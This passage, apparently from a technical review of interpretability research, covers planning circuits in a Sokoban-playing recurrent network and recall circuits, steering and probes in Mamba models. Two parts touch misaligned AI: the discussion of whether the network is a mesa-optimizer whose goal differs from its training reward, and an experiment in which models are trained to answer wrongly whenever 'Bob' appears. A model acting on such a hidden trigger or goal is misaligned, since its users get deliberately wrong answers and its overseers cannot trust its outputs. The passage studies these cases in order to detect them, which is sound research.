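They also set the probe's scores for the other directions to zero. On average, this changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases and the agent's in 7.1%. The network tended not to follow interventions that would have trapped a box against a wall, so they also reported best-case scores, which count an intervention as successful if at least one of the three alternative directions works. These scores were 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

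When the intervention stopped, the network usually returned to a better plan. It evidently rebuilds the plan as it runs, and probing individual states cannot explain this.

### Channels that hold a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went back to the network from the 2024 study and inspected all 96 channels of its hidden state by hand. Many of them turned out to need no probe at all. In a channel for pushes to the right, for example, the squares from which a box will be pushed right stand out from the rest. (In some channels they stand out as negative values, and in many the whole picture is shifted by a square or two.)

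| Group | Channels | What the values mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | Movement in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

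The paper calls the first three groups path channels, of which there are 59.

Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both kinds when two boxes will leave the same square in different directions, for example when one will soon go right and another will later go down. At first, the short-term "right" channel and the long-term "down" channel are both active at that square, and the short-term "right" channel keeps the input gate of the short-term "down" channel nearly closed there. After the first box has passed, the "right" channel becomes inactive, the gate can open, and the stored "down" enters the short-term "down" channel.

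The Sokoban network stores its plan mainly in its hidden state, whereas the agreement LSTM relies mainly on its cell state. Replacing the Sokoban network's old cell state with its average at the start of every step lowered the solve rate by only 21.3%, and replacing the forget gate with its average lowered it by 2.7%. Doing the same to the hidden state or any other gate left the network unable to solve any level. The plan therefore persists mainly because the kernels copy it from one hidden state to the next, and they can extend or erase it as they do so.

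### How a path grows and shrinks

For a single row of squares, we can write a much simplified version of what the kernels do to a channel for pushes to the right. With $r_x$ for the channel's value at square $x$, and without gates or squashing functions, the update is

$$r_x \leftarrow r_x + a\,r_{x-1} + b\,r_{x+1} + s_x$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive weights and $s_x$ is input from the board.

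The weight $a$ extends a path forwards, because a box pushed right from square $x-1$ lands on square $x$ and can go right again from there. The weight $b$ extends a path backwards, because if a box should go right from square $x+1$, pushing it right from square $x$ is a way to get it to $x+1$. Taufeeque and colleagues call these weights plan extension kernels and regard them as part of a learned model of the game, because they encode where a push takes a box.

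Suppose a box is on square 1 and the target is square 6. The encoder, the part of the network that reads the board, activates the channel at square 1, where the box starts, and at square 5, from which the box must be pushed onto the target. One update extends the path to squares 2 and 4, and a second joins the two ends at square 3. Extending the path only forwards from square 1 would take four updates to reach square 5.

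Other kernels make paths turn, for instance by carrying activity from a "down" channel into a "right" channel. Their weights are smaller, so paths tend to run straight until something blocks them.

The encoder and the object channels stop a path from growing past the target or into a wall by making $s_x$ negative at such squares. The extension kernels spread negative values just as they spread positive ones, so an obstacle at the end of a path can erase the path from that end, and a different route can replace it.

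Several routes may also start from the same square. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another there, so a channel that is slightly more active soon suppresses the others. The long-term channels are not part of this mutual inhibition, so they can store a later push through the same square.

### One box with two routes

One of the paper's examples is a level in which a box can reach the target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. The network chooses between the two routes as follows:

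1. In the first step, the encoder activates the beginnings and ends of both routes. On the box's own square, the "down" and "right" channels are about equally active.
2. Over the next few ticks, the straight kernels lengthen all these pieces and the turning kernels take them around the corners. Both routes are now partly visible in the state.
3. By the end of the second step, "down" has won on the box's square. The two routes are equally long, but the "down" channels reinforce themselves more strongly than the "right" channels do, which breaks the tie.
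4. The extension kernels spread this result along the routes, so the chosen one becomes stable and the other fades.

To push a box down, the agent has to stand above it. Another kernel therefore copies the "down" path into a channel for the agent's movements, shifted up by one square. The agent's channels also have extension kernels, which build a path from the agent to the box. The next-action channels then pick out the move at the agent's current square and spread it over the whole board, where the final part of the network can read it. After the move, the encoder detects the new positions of the agent and the box and cancels the completed part of the path.

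Taufeeque and colleagues tested the competition by removing the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels. Both routes then stayed active.

They also followed a path that went wrong on a 20 × 20 board. It grew backwards from the target, ran into a wall, turned, and ran into another wall. Negative values spread back from the second wall until an alternative turning became active, which eventually connected with the path from the box. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network kept a route straight through it. They repeated this test on 512 levels, choosing moments when part of a path had lost more than half its activity just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Reversing the negative value prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the other uses of negative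 values in short-term channels, such as the competition between directions.

### Erasing what the channels remember

To test whether the path channels carry the plan between steps, the researchers set a group of channels to zero in the previous state, then let the network recompute them from the current observation and its other channels. This removes the information stored in those channels but keeps whatever the network can recompute.

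Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The difference isn't only due to group size, since doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. The path channels therefore store much more of what the network needs than the other channels do.

This ablation measures where the network stores information, and is weaker evidence about which channels it uses. The other 37 channels include the next-action channels, through which the plan reaches the output. The network can recompute those at every step, so they need no long memory and the ablation should affect them little. The network may therefore still need the other 37 channels, despite the small loss from them.

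### Probe directions against single channels

The same paper compares its channels with the earlier probes. On 10,000 moves, the researchers changed the channels to make the agent choose a different move from the network's original choice, and counted a success if this worked for any alternative move. The probe scores are the best-case results from 2024.

| What the intervention changed | Success (%) |
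|---|---|
| Next-action channels, after pooling over the board | 99.7 ± 0.2 |
| Next-action channels, before pooling | 98.9 ± 0.4 |
| Box and agent movement channels together | 88.1 ± 1.9 |
| Box movement channels | 86.3 ± 2.1 |
| Probe for box directions | 82.5 ± 2.5 |
| Agent movement channels | 53.2 ± 2.1 |
| Probe for agent directions | 20.7 ± 0.7 |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation". They attribute this to the probe giving weight to every channel that helps it predict, including channels that merely correlate with the plan. Moving the state along the probe's direction then changes those correlated channels too.

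The evidence for boxes doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The channels and the probe differ by 3.8 percentage points, and their stated margins of error overlap, from 84.2 to 88.4 for the channels and from 80.0 to 85.0 for the probe. The levels may also have differed in difficulty, because the 2024 study used hard levels and the later one used medium levels except where stated. The probe's direction still changes the network's behaviour as intended in about four out of five cases, which makes it causal by any ordinary standard.

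For the agent's directions, however, changing the channels worked more than twice as often as using the probe, and chance can't explain a gap of 32.5 points. The paper notes that the agent channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and that the test included both pushing and non-pushing moves. This would explain why both scores are low, but not why the probe's is so much lower. The explanation about correlated channels seems plausible here, and it agrees with the finding in Gemma that a probe's weights poorly predicted which features mattered.

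Even so, interventions using probe directions for the agent's path had success rates of 90.1% to 98.8% in Bush and colleagues' experiment. In those levels, the agent first had to walk to the boxes without pushing anything, and the researchers intervened on many squares at every step rather than on one decision. An intervention's success rate depends heavily on the situation and the definition of success, as well as on the direction.

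Probing and channel analysis also overlap. Checking whether a single channel predicts the agent's moves is a simple form of probing, with one input and no training. The path channels mark almost the same properties that the earlier probes had been trained to predict for each square, and Bush and colleagues had already described the agent's search as running from both ends. Without that work, it would have been much harder to know what to look for in 96 channels and thousands of kernels. Studying the kernels showed how a path gets longer, why it stops at a wall, and how one route suppresses another, which the probes could not show.

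### Stronger kernels for larger boards

If the extension kernels build the plan, we should be able to change how far a plan reaches by changing them. The network trained only on 10 × 10 boards, including the outer walls. Its layers can run on a board of any size, but the part that chooses the move cannot, so the researchers replaced that part with a probe for the next action. The probe agreed with the part it replaced 77.9% of the time.

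With this replacement, the network solved a winding level at sizes up to 15 × 15 but no larger. It solved the level with the two walls at 20 × 20 but failed at 30 × 30 and 40 × 40. On the largest board, the path faded after 10 to 15 squares.

If each extension passes on a fixed share of the previous square's activity, a share of 0.85 leaves only about 4% after 20 squares. Multiplying the weight by 1.2 raises the share to 1.02, so the path no longer fades.

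Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied all the kernels that read hidden states, $W_1$ and $W_2$ in the formula above, by 1.2. The network could then solve the winding level up to 25 × 25 and the other one at 40 × 40. (The main text of the paper gives the factor for the 40 × 40 level as 1.4. The appendix gives 1.2 and shows that with 1.4 the plan gets stuck in a loop, so 1.2 is probably correct.)

This use of the explanation is impressive because nobody retrained the network. But it is a less specific test of the extension kernels, because the change also strengthened every other connection between hidden states, including those that make directions compete. Strengthening only the kernels of the path channels did not work as well. The experiment shows that fading activity was a large part of the problem, but not which of the stronger connections solved it.

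### What the account leaves out

The 21 unlabeled channels make up more than a fifth of the hidden state. The researchers describe them as not very useful, which fits the ablation result, since removing the memory of these channels and 16 others caused a fairly small loss.

The labels are also only approximate. To check them, the researchers predicted each channel's values from the objects on the board and the future moves of the boxes and the agent. For the box channels, the average correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.66, compared with 0.21 when they used the objects alone. For the agent channels, the average correlation was 0.51. The labels are therefore informative, but even a correlation of 0.66 accounts for less than half of the variation. The researchers consider these correlations lower bounds, because a linear prediction misses rejected routes and the gradual growth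 of a path.

The kernels are less regular than the one-row formula. The clear forward and backward patterns are averages over many kernels. Most individual kernels deviate from the ideal pattern, often by being shifted or including an extra square or two.

Some of the agent's behaviour remains unexplained. It sometimes moves one box part of the way, goes to another and then comes back, which saves walking, but the account does not explain what triggers the switch. Small changes to the agent's position or to an obstacle can also change the network's route for no apparent reason.

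Almost all of this detail comes from one network. For four others, trained from different random starting weights, the researchers labelled channels automatically by how well each predicted future moves. They found between 28 and 36 movement channels in each, compared with 38 by the same method in the main network. The averaged extension kernels looked alike in all of them, and most showed the same competition between directions. This is good evidence that training tends to produce a similar solution, but they ran the ablations and interventions only on the main network. Researchers have also used probes to find signs of plans in a smaller DRC with one layer and one tick, and in a network without recurrence, but no one has traced the weights that build those plans.

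### The claim of a learned optimiser

In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues also present the Sokoban network as proof that mesa-optimizers exist. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Such a system's goal could differ from the one its designers trained it for.

The network arguably has both a planning process and something like a measure of value. Targets produce positive activity, obstacles produce negative activity, and both kinds spread along possible routes until the network follows the strongest route. This measure differs from the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 points for every step, which favors shorter routes, but the strength of a route does not seem to encode its length.

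The network seems to prefer whichever route connects first. To show this, the researchers set up a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and started the network from a state in which each route was missing only two squares. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. In normal play, the shorter route usually connects first because it takes less time to build.

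In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had come to nearly the opposite conclusion about the same network, though with low confidence. They reported that it does not search by generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They found no sign of rival plans coexisting, no way for the network to decide between them, and no probe that could read off a value for each plan. The benefit of thinking time also did not match the amount of work a standard search program needed for a level.

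The later study answers part of this by showing two routes active at once and identifying the weights that choose between them. It leaves open whether the network evaluates the routes. A path's strength depends on whether it connects without hitting a wall, on how soon it does so, and on fixed biases such as the stronger self-connection of "down". The study calls this a crude measure of value, but it could also be described as a race between paths that a good path usually wins. The network qualifies as an optimiser if that only requires building candidate plans and selecting one that reaches a target. A stricter definition would require it to compare the plans' predicted results against a goal that it represents separately, and there is no evidence yet that it does this.

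The experiment with two routes is also weak evidence that the agent has a goal that differs from the training reward. The researchers had to write an artificial state into the network to make it choose the longer route, and the result is equally consistent with the network having learned a good heuristic for finding short routes. A more direct test would be to write the target signal into the object channels at an empty square, then see whether the agent pushes boxes there and finds another route if a wall blocks the first.

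## Recall of names and facts in Mamba

Like the three-layer Sokoban network, a Mamba language model passes information between layers as well as from step to step. The version with 370 million parameters has 48 layers, each with its own state, and reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words.

Each layer can move information between tokens in two ways. A short convolution mixes each token with the few before it, and the state-space update then carries information over any distance. A side branch, computed only from the current position, multiplies the result, much like an LSTM's output gate. The layer adds its output to the residual stream, a running total for each token that passes up through the layers. Because information moves both along the text and up through the layers, a description of a circuit has to give a layer and a token for each component.

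### Finding the name that appears once

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how Mamba completes sentences such as "Friends Anna, Ben and Clara went to the park. Clara and Anna gave a book to". The correct answer is "Ben", the only name that appears once. The model gets about 96% of these sentences right.

For each sentence, researchers wrote a corrupted version with one name changed so that the answer was different. They then patched activations from the corrupted run into the original run, one layer and one token at a time. Patching layer 0 or layer 39 shifted the answer most. Removing either of these layers also reduced accuracy the most, whereas the researchers could remove about half of the 48 layers with little loss of accuracy.

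A layer can matter because it moves information between tokens or because it changes each token in place. To tell these apart, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso gave the convolutions of all layers corrupted inputs, which stopped the relevant information from moving between tokens. They then restored one layer at a time, always the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was restored first every time, and layer 15 was in every final set. Layer 0 was missing from 82% of the sets, so it mostly seems to work in place. This procedure finds one set of layers that is enough to reach this accuracy, and other sets might work too.

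### Names that arrive one token late

Information about a name enters the state of layer 39 at the token after the name. In the example, "Clara" enters at "went". Layer 39's own convolution, rather than an earlier layer, moves the name forward. The convolution has separate weights for the current token and for each earlier one, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could patch each part separately. They found that the part that mattered reads the previous token.

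They next tried to replace one name with another. For each name, they averaged the input to layer 39's state-space update at the token after the name. They kept a separate average $\mu$ for each of the five places where a name can occur. To swap names, they changed the input $x$ to

$$\tilde x = x - \mu_{\text{old}} + \mu_{\text{new}}$$

This swap made the model prefer the intended name more than 95% of the time. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso conclude that layer 39 represents names linearly. But the swap changes what enters the state before the state combines the names, so it doesn't show that each name has its own subspace in the state, which was the question in the copying networks.

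The averages for the first three names were interchangeable across positions, but much less compatible with those for the two names in the second sentence. Layer 39 thus seems to receive a different code for a name that has already occurred. An earlier layer must supply this code, because the window of layer 39's convolution is too short to include the first mention. The study locates the names and shows how to replace them, but does not explain how the model rules out the two repeated names, which is the most important part to understand because the task is to avoid repetition.

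### Estimating every connection at once

Testing each connection between layers by patching takes one run per connection, and many more if each token counts separately. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects from gradients instead. If $o_i$ is the output of layer $i$ at a token, and $r_j$ the input of a later layer $j$ at the same token, the estimated effect of patching the connection on the measure $m$ is

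$$\big(o_i^{\text{corrupted}} - o_i\big)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial r_j}$$

The usual method sums these estimates over all tokens. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso kept the estimates for each token separate, a method they call positional edge attribution patching. They then searched for the smallest set of connections that still gave 85% accuracy.

The result was localized to layer 39, but not to particular layers before it, since almost every earlier layer sends layer 39 information about each name. Layer 39's outgoing connections matter mainly at the last token. Cutting all of them at other tokens lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%.

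Gradients describe the effects of small changes, so they can be inaccurate for a larger change such as swapping a name. The researchers reduced this problem by averaging gradients over partly patched runs. They also ran a slower search that patched each connection directly, starting from a version of the circuit without separate tokens. The pruned circuit was right 88% of the time on new sentences and again included the shift by one token.

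### Continuing a repeated pair

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, found the same delay in a smaller Mamba with 130 million parameters and 24 layers. They studied induction, in which a model that has seen B follow A earlier in the text predicts B when A appears again.

They used path patching, which changes activations along one chosen route and holds the other routes at their original values. It led them backwards through the circuit:

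1. They replaced the first B with another token and patched each layer's state just before the second A. Layer 17 had the largest effect and layer 20 a weaker one, while the other layers hardly mattered.
2. They patched the input to layer 17's state at each token. The important information entered at the token after B.
3. They patched what the convolution receives there. Both A and B mattered, so the convolution brings the pair together before the state stores it.

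When a transformer reads token A followed by token B, one attention head marks B's position with A. When A appears again, a second head finds that position and copies B. Wang and colleagues argue that Mamba and transformers use the same algorithm, because each stores a pair and looks it up by its first member. The similarity is in the overall design, and they did not measure it. Neither they nor Ensign and Garriga-Alonso know why Mamba waits one token before writing.

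### Facts stored in the weights

In both of these tasks the answer is in the prompt. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, studied facts that the model learned in training, such as the sport Michael Jordan played. They used the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion parameters, and ran each of 400 facts three times:

- In the clean run, the model read a prompt like "Michael Jordan professionally played" and they recorded its activations.
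- In the corrupted run, they replaced the subject with another one, such as Pelé, so that the answer changed from basketball to soccer.
- In the patched run, the model read the corrupted prompt, but they restored one activation from the clean run.

They measured how much of the original answer's probability came back:

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

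If "basketball" has a probability of 0.8 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.45 in the patched run, the effect is 0.5.

Restoring the residual stream worked at the last token of the subject, in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt, where the effect jumped to about 1 after layer 46. The effect at the end of the prompt is unsurprising, because restoring the final token late in the network restores most of what determines the answer. The effect at the subject suggests that the model retrieves the subject's properties as soon as it has processed the full name, and later moves the relevant one to the end of the prompt.

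The same two places matter in transformers, but the roles of the components differ. In Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size, the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, matter at the subject but not at the end, while attention matters mainly at the end. In Mamba, the output of the state-space update also matters only at the end, but no component matters only at the subject. The side branch comes closest, but its effect is very weak.

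Sharma and colleagues tested which components pass on the subject's information by restoring the residual stream at the subject while holding one component at its corrupted values. Holding the layers' whole output reduced the effect of restoration most, followed by the side branch and then the state-space part. The whole output includes the other two, which partly explains this order. The results still show that both parts contribute at the subject, so Mamba's factual recall does not rely on a single type of component.

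### What editing and blocking add

Sharma and colleagues also changed facts by editing the weights. They used ROME, which takes the vector $k$ that a weight matrix $W$ receives for a subject and finds an output $v$ that would produce the new answer. It then adds a rank-one matrix $\Delta$ so that $(W + \Delta)k \approx v$, with little effect on other subjects. On 2,000 test facts, the edits worked at many early and middle layers, and worked best on the matrix that produces each layer's output.

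A successful edit shows that a layer can influence the answer, but it doesn't show that the original fact was stored there. The fact is unlikely to be stored in every layer where an edit works. Earlier work on transformers also found that the layers patching identifies are not always the best ones to edit.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba" also tests whether a linear function can replace the model's step from subject to answer. The paper estimates a function for each relation from Jacobians averaged over five examples. These functions reproduced more than half of the model's answers for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. For the other relations, a probe or edit that assumes a linear lookup would probably miss much of what the model does.

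In a transformer, researchers can cut the attention link between two particular tokens, but this method carried over to Mamba only in part. In a state-space layer with given coefficients, researchers can also separate out the contribution of a single earlier input. But Mamba's convolution and a nonlinear function mix neighbouring tokens before they reach the state, so Sharma and colleagues could only block a token's information from all later tokens at once.

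They did this on 700 facts, in windows of ten layers. Blocking the subject did damage in the early layers, where the model has to combine the parts of a name, and again around layers 43 to 48, where the subject's information seems to move to the end. Blocking the words that express the relation lowered the answer's probability by up to half in the early middle layers. These results fit the patching results, but because blocking also affects the tokens in between, they don't show which token used the information.

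### Lenses, steering and probes on the residual stream

In *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) tested interpretability methods that do not involve finding circuits. They applied these methods to Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent language model.

The logit lens applies the model's output layer to the residual stream at an earlier layer to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. The tuned lens first applies a linear map and an offset, trained separately for each layer to match the model's final prediction. In both recurrent models, as in transformers, the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved with depth. At Mamba's early layers the lenses mostly return the token just read, because Mamba uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to score its predictions.

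To steer the models, Paulo and colleagues took the average difference between activations for answers that show a behaviour, such as making things up, and answers that do not. Adding this vector to Mamba's residual stream changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with at most 0.2 in a similar transformer. Steering had little effect on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or refusal in either model.

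They also steered the recurrent state, which a transformer does not have. A single change to RWKV's state just before the answer made it write a story in French after an English request. In Mamba and RWKV, steering both the state and the residual stream had slightly more effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of the two effects. This makes sense if changing the residual stream already changes the state.

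The researchers trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes to identify the right answer on easy questions that mentioned "Alice", and tested them on hard questions that mentioned "Bob". A standard linear probe scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer at ranking true answers above false ones, where 0.5 is chance. The right answer therefore remained decodable even when the model had learned not to give it.

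All these lenses and probes read the residual stream, which both architectures have, so it is not very surprising that they carried over. Their success provides little evidence about whether one can read the recurrent state.

### A probe that found nothing in the state

Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, hoped to use Mamba's state as a ready-made summary of a sentence. They ran the 130-million-parameter model to the end of each sentence and trained a probe with one hidden layer on the final state. One test was CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled grammatically acceptable or unacceptable. The probe classified all 1,043 test sentences as acceptable, including the 322 labelled unacceptable. Its Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a constant guess, was 0.000 in all three training runs. Probes on the model's token outputs reached a correlation of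 about 0.25.

Wagh and Singh point out that the states all have nearly the same direction. The average cosine similarity between the states for two sentences was 0.9999, where 1 means an identical direction. They argue that the probe therefore received an almost constant input. They hypothesize that Mamba's weights push every input into the state along a similar line.

The score is better evidence of an unsuitable probe than of missing information. Mamba's state has 16 entries for each channel, and Wagh and Singh averaged them before training the probe. The model instead takes a weighted sum of the entries, using weights $C_t$ that depend on the current token. For example, a channel with two entries might hold (0.3, −0.3) after one sentence and (−0.3, 0.3) after another. Both average to zero, but weighted sums with the weights (1, −1) give 0.6 and −0.6.

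States with a high cosine similarity can still be distinguishable. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a similarity of 0.9998, but the sign of the second entry separates them perfectly. A probe may have trouble learning this difference because the shared part is so large. Wagh and Singh rescaled each vector, but subtracting the average over all sentences would have removed the shared part more directly.

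Their other results also suggest that the input was not constant. The same averaged state gave 79.0% accuracy on film-review sentiment in a single training run, compared with about 50% for a constant guess. Token outputs taken at regular intervals were even more alike than the averaged states in their test of sentence similarity (0.9999 against 0.9992), yet probes on such outputs did not fail on CoLA. The uniform direction therefore can't be the whole explanation.

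Grammatical acceptability may be hard to read from this model, since the scores for its token outputs are low. A fairer test of the state would keep all 16 entries, remove the average over sentences, and compare the result with a readout that uses the model's own $C_t$.

### Reading the state through the model's weights

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's weights to read its state. In the task, the model sees pairs of keys and values, such as "A 6 B 3 C 7", and should answer the query "B" with "3". The paper studies a simplified one-layer Mamba that has no gates or nonlinear functions, and its state does not decay. The convolution joins each token to the one before it, so the layer can store a key and its value together.

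Each key has a direction $k$ and each value a direction $v$. Storing a pair adds the matrix $v k^\top$ to the state:

$$H = \sum_n v_n k_n^\top$$

For a small example, give the three keys the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), and give 6, 3 and 7 the same three directions in that order. The pairs A–6, B–3 and C–7 then add up to the state

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

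Nothing in these four numbers looks like three facts. To read them, one multiplies the state by every key direction on one side and every value direction on the other. The entry for a key and a value is $v^\top H k$:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 3 | −0.75 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| 7 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 1.5 |

The largest entry in each column gives the stored value. The other entries are not zero, because three directions cannot all be at right angles in two dimensions. With more pairs in the same space, this interference can make the entry for a wrong value larger than the correct one.

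Koren and colleagues did the same with a trained model. They obtained the key directions from the weights that turn a query into $C_t$, and the value directions from the weights that turn the state into an output. The state looked random until they projected it onto these directions, after which it closely matched the table of stored pairs.

The result is less surprising than the pictures make it look, because in this simplified model each column of the projected table is essentially the set of scores the model would output for a query on that key. A model that answers every query correctly must therefore produce roughly the right table. The projection shows all the answers at once, without training a probe or choosing labels. The table is a linear function of the state, so a linear probe with enough examples could learn to read the value for any one key. In this respect the code differs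 from the onion code in the small copying networks.

The weights provide stronger evidence for the mechanism. Many sets of weights can compute the same function, because one matrix can rotate the directions and the next can rotate them back. Koren and colleagues therefore examined products of matrices, which these rotations don't change. As predicted, queries matched only stored keys, and the output used only stored values. Recall failed completely without the convolution.

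The account also predicts when recall will fail. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, $F$ pairs, $D$ embedding dimensions and $N$ state entries per channel, the chance of a correct answer to a single query is approximately

$$p \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{F+N}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $V = 1{,}024$, $D = 64$ and $N = 16$, this gives about 97% for 16 pairs, 81% for 32 and 44% for 64. The best of several trained models at each size followed the predicted curve closely. One-layer models with Mamba's gates and nonlinear functions followed it too, after an adjustment to one constant.

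In the simplified model, the layer writes a pair as soon as it reads the value. The one-token delay in the pretrained models is therefore not necessary for recall, and the simplified circuit differs slightly from the one in those models. Koren and colleagues tested pretrained models of the related Mamba-2 design and found that recall fell as the number of pairs grew, but they showed the projected table only for the simplified model.

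### Choosing features and directions

Researchers can also read activations without choosing labels by training a sparse autoencoder, like the one in the Gemma study, in which only a few features are active at a time. Wang and colleagues trained such autoencoders on the residual streams of Mamba and Pythia, with 24,576 features for each vector of 768 numbers. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most. The average correlation was 0.74, almost as high as the 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to one particular token. Correlated activity doesn't show that either model uses the matched features.

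Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, used an autoencoder differently, to compress 768 numbers into 230 that summarise the main variation. To choose what to change, they first split the weights of the 130-million-parameter Mamba into components that are each active only some of the time. They then used an entropy to measure how evenly each layer relied on its components. It was highest at layer 20, which they call a bottleneck. In that layer, they looked for parts of the activations, which they call subspaces, that varied strongly with the size of Mamba's state updates. They set each subspace to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token.

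Multiplying the selected subspaces by 5 or 2 improved scores by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. But in one of the paper's checks, on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, amplifying the selected subspaces in layer 20 gave 72.5% accuracy, the same as the unmodified model. Amplifying random subspaces gave 67.0%, and amplifying those with the highest variance gave 33.5%. Elsewhere the paper reports a gain of 17.5% on IFEval and calls it the largest for Mamba, although it gives the average gain as 23.32%.

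The comparison with high-variance subspaces still suggests that high variance is a poor guide to which subspaces one can safely change. It is hard to say how much the ablation step helped, because the step before it also selects for high variance.

Mohan and colleagues also tested factual recall. Ablating the subspaces raised Mamba's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 46% to 475% across all nine kinds of fact. For capital cities, it rose from 40 to 231, while in a small GPT-2 transformer it fell from 121 to 79. They give the increase for Mamba as 394.1%, but that figure is for one kind of fact, the original network of a television programme.

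They take this as a sign that Mamba stores facts in relatively few, overlapping subspaces. But their search for strong variation selected 668 of the 768 subspaces. Removing that many could damage almost any ability, and it leaves only 100 for comparison.

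## Boundary tokens in Mamba: units a probe selects and units that matter

Mohan and colleagues chose what to remove from Mamba by how strongly it varied with the size of the state updates. Many studies similarly find the units that respond most to something, then treat them as the circuit for it. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, tested this approach on units that respond to the start of a text.

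### How Mamba decides what to write

At every token, a Mamba layer computes positive numbers, written Δ, that help set both $A_t$ and $B_t$, the coefficients of its state update. For one entry of the state, the update is

$$h_t = e^{-a\Delta_t}\,h_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, b_t\, x_t$$

where $a$ is a fixed positive number and $b_t$ depends on the token. If Δ is close to 0, the entry keeps its old value and ignores the token. If Δ is large, the old value disappears and the token replaces it. *Mamba* (2023), the paper that introduced the architecture, showed that in the simplest case Δ works like the gate of an older recurrent network. It also suggested that a large Δ could clear the state where one document ends and another begins.

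Jiang and Zhang found that Δ does respond strongly at boundaries, namely at newlines and at the special token that opens a text. They call this the state sink, after the attention sink in transformers, which give the first token a disproportionate share of attention. (*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) also reports a first-token sink, in Falcon-Mamba-7B, but it measures how strongly later tokens draw on the first one instead of measuring Δ.)

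In Mamba-1, every channel has its own Δ. Mamba-2 groups channels into heads, and the channels in each head share one Δ. Jiang and Zhang therefore studied single channels in Mamba-1 and whole heads in Mamba-2.

### A probe without training

They sorted tokens into four classes: start-of-text, newline, punctuation and a class of ordinary words. For each unit and class, they averaged the input to softplus, the function that produces Δ and keeps it positive. A unit counted as responding to a class if its average on that class exceeded its average on other tokens by more than 0.5.

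A unit that responds only to the start-of-text token is a start-of-text specialist. A unit that responds to two classes is a dual unit, and one that responds to three or more is a generalist. In the largest models, 29.4% of Mamba-1 channels were start-of-text specialists, compared with 5.0% of Mamba-2 heads.

Jiang and Zhang call this rule a probe, but it isn't trained, so it can't memorise labels and needs no control task. It also has no accuracy to report. However, like the plots of single units in the arithmetic GRU, it would miss a code spread over several units. It shows which units respond, while a trained probe shows what one can decode from them together. When Jiang and Zhang trained a linear classifier to recognise token classes from Δ activations, it was at least 99.6% accurate on both the specialist heads and the dual heads, so its accuracy did not distinguish the two groups. The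 study is therefore mainly about selecting units by their responses, and less about trained probes.

Meeting the threshold also doesn't ensure that a unit's gate is "on". Jiang and Zhang chose 0.5 because softplus turns an activation of 0.5 into a Δ of about 0.97, which they regard as "on", but they apply the threshold to a difference between two averages. A unit whose activation rises from −4 to −3.5 meets the threshold, although its Δ rises only from 0.018 to 0.030. Some specialists may therefore barely open their gates at the start of a text.

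### The experiments and their controls

Jiang and Zhang registered the design and their main predictions before running the experiments. The full grid combined four models, six interventions, seven sets of units, six ranges of layers, four tasks and three random seeds, for a total of 12,096 combinations. They evaluated 6,048 of these and postponed two of the tasks.

The main intervention silences a unit by zeroing the side branch that multiplies its output. The researchers then measured how much the model's loss rose, in nats, on the first eight tokens after the start-of-text token and at places where the next token should be a newline. A rise of one nat means the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 2.7.

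As a control, they silenced equally large random sets of other units and subtracted the average rise this caused. They used 30 random sets for the main Mamba-2 comparisons and three elsewhere.

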